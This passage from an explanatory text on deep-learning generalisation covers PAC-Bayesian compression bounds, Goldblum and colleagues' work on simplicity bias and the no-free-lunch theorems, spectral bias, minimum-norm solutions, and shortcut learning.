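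For the theory, Wilson turns to the PAC-Bayesian bounds. A version that allows mistakes on the examples says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in a countable class satisfies

error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of examples and P(h) the probability that h received beforehand. Unlike a bound based on the VC dimension, it depends on the function that training found. Take δ = 0.05 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. If one can compress the trained network to 10,000 bits, the last term is about 0.26. For random labels there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings to share the probability, so a typical one receives no more than about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ under any prior. The last term is then 1.07, and the bound correctly promises nothing. One theory thus covers both of Zhang and colleagues' runs, provided that training on true labels ends at a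 function the prior favours.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data and neural networks both tend toward low complexity. They used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, even though they look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which mean nothing in a table. A bound on their error, based on their compressed size, came close to the actual error.

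Goldblum and colleagues measured the preference for simplicity directly in language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned number sequences exponentially lower probability as the arithmetic formula needed to produce them grew longer. Training on human text could have caused this, so they also generated strings of ten binary symbols using GPT-2 networks with random weights. Strings that repeat a short block came up exponentially more often than irregular ones, and training on text strengthened this tendency.

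They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions about which biases to build into a model. This is persuasive against Wolpert's uniform average, under which typical data are almost incompressible. It does not refute the worst-case theorem, which their own results illustrate, because a network that favours simple functions fails on complex ones. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a soft preference over a class containing every function ensures that some function will fit, but prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. The datasets in these experiments are evidence that it often does, although people chose to collect them, usually because they expected to find a pattern.

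### Simple in which sense?

In this literature, "simple" can mean that a function varies slowly, or that its output has a short Lempel-Ziv parse, compresses to a small file, or can be generated by a short program. These properties often go together, but not always. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured how fast the functions learned by image classifiers vary. The classifiers showed spectral bias, but changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that vary faster overall and more slowly only near the examples of each category. This is evidence against smoothness everywhere as the explanation for the networks' accuracy.

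Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with linear models. When gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from zero weights, it finds the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among those that fit the data. This is a soft preference that nobody had to build in. But on MNIST, preparing the images differently halved the error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, even though it raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

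The preference also depends on how the network is built. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* shows that two-layer networks whose units lack an adjustable threshold cannot represent odd frequencies, including some slow waves. Mingard and colleagues found that widening the distribution of initial weights changed the preference in networks with hyperbolic tangent units, but hardly changed it in networks whose units compute max(u, 0). Goldblum and colleagues concede that transformers, the design behind most language models, fail on some problems that a short program solves, because they do only a bounded amount of computation on each input. This is one reason for caution about the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff induction benefits machine learning.

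A preference for simple functions can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut, which relies on a superficial feature that happens to go with the right answer in the available data. Suppose the botanist photographs all her sprouted trays in the morning and all her bare ones in the evening. A network can then learn "bright picture means sprouted", which is simpler than recognising a seedling. This rule will work on photographs taken the same way but fail when she changes her routine. The change breaks the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so the failure doesn't contradict the bounds.

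Mingard and colleagues think the preference for simplicity largely explains why large networks predict at all. They expect other biases, including some that arise during training, to help explain why one good network beats another, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from these other biases.
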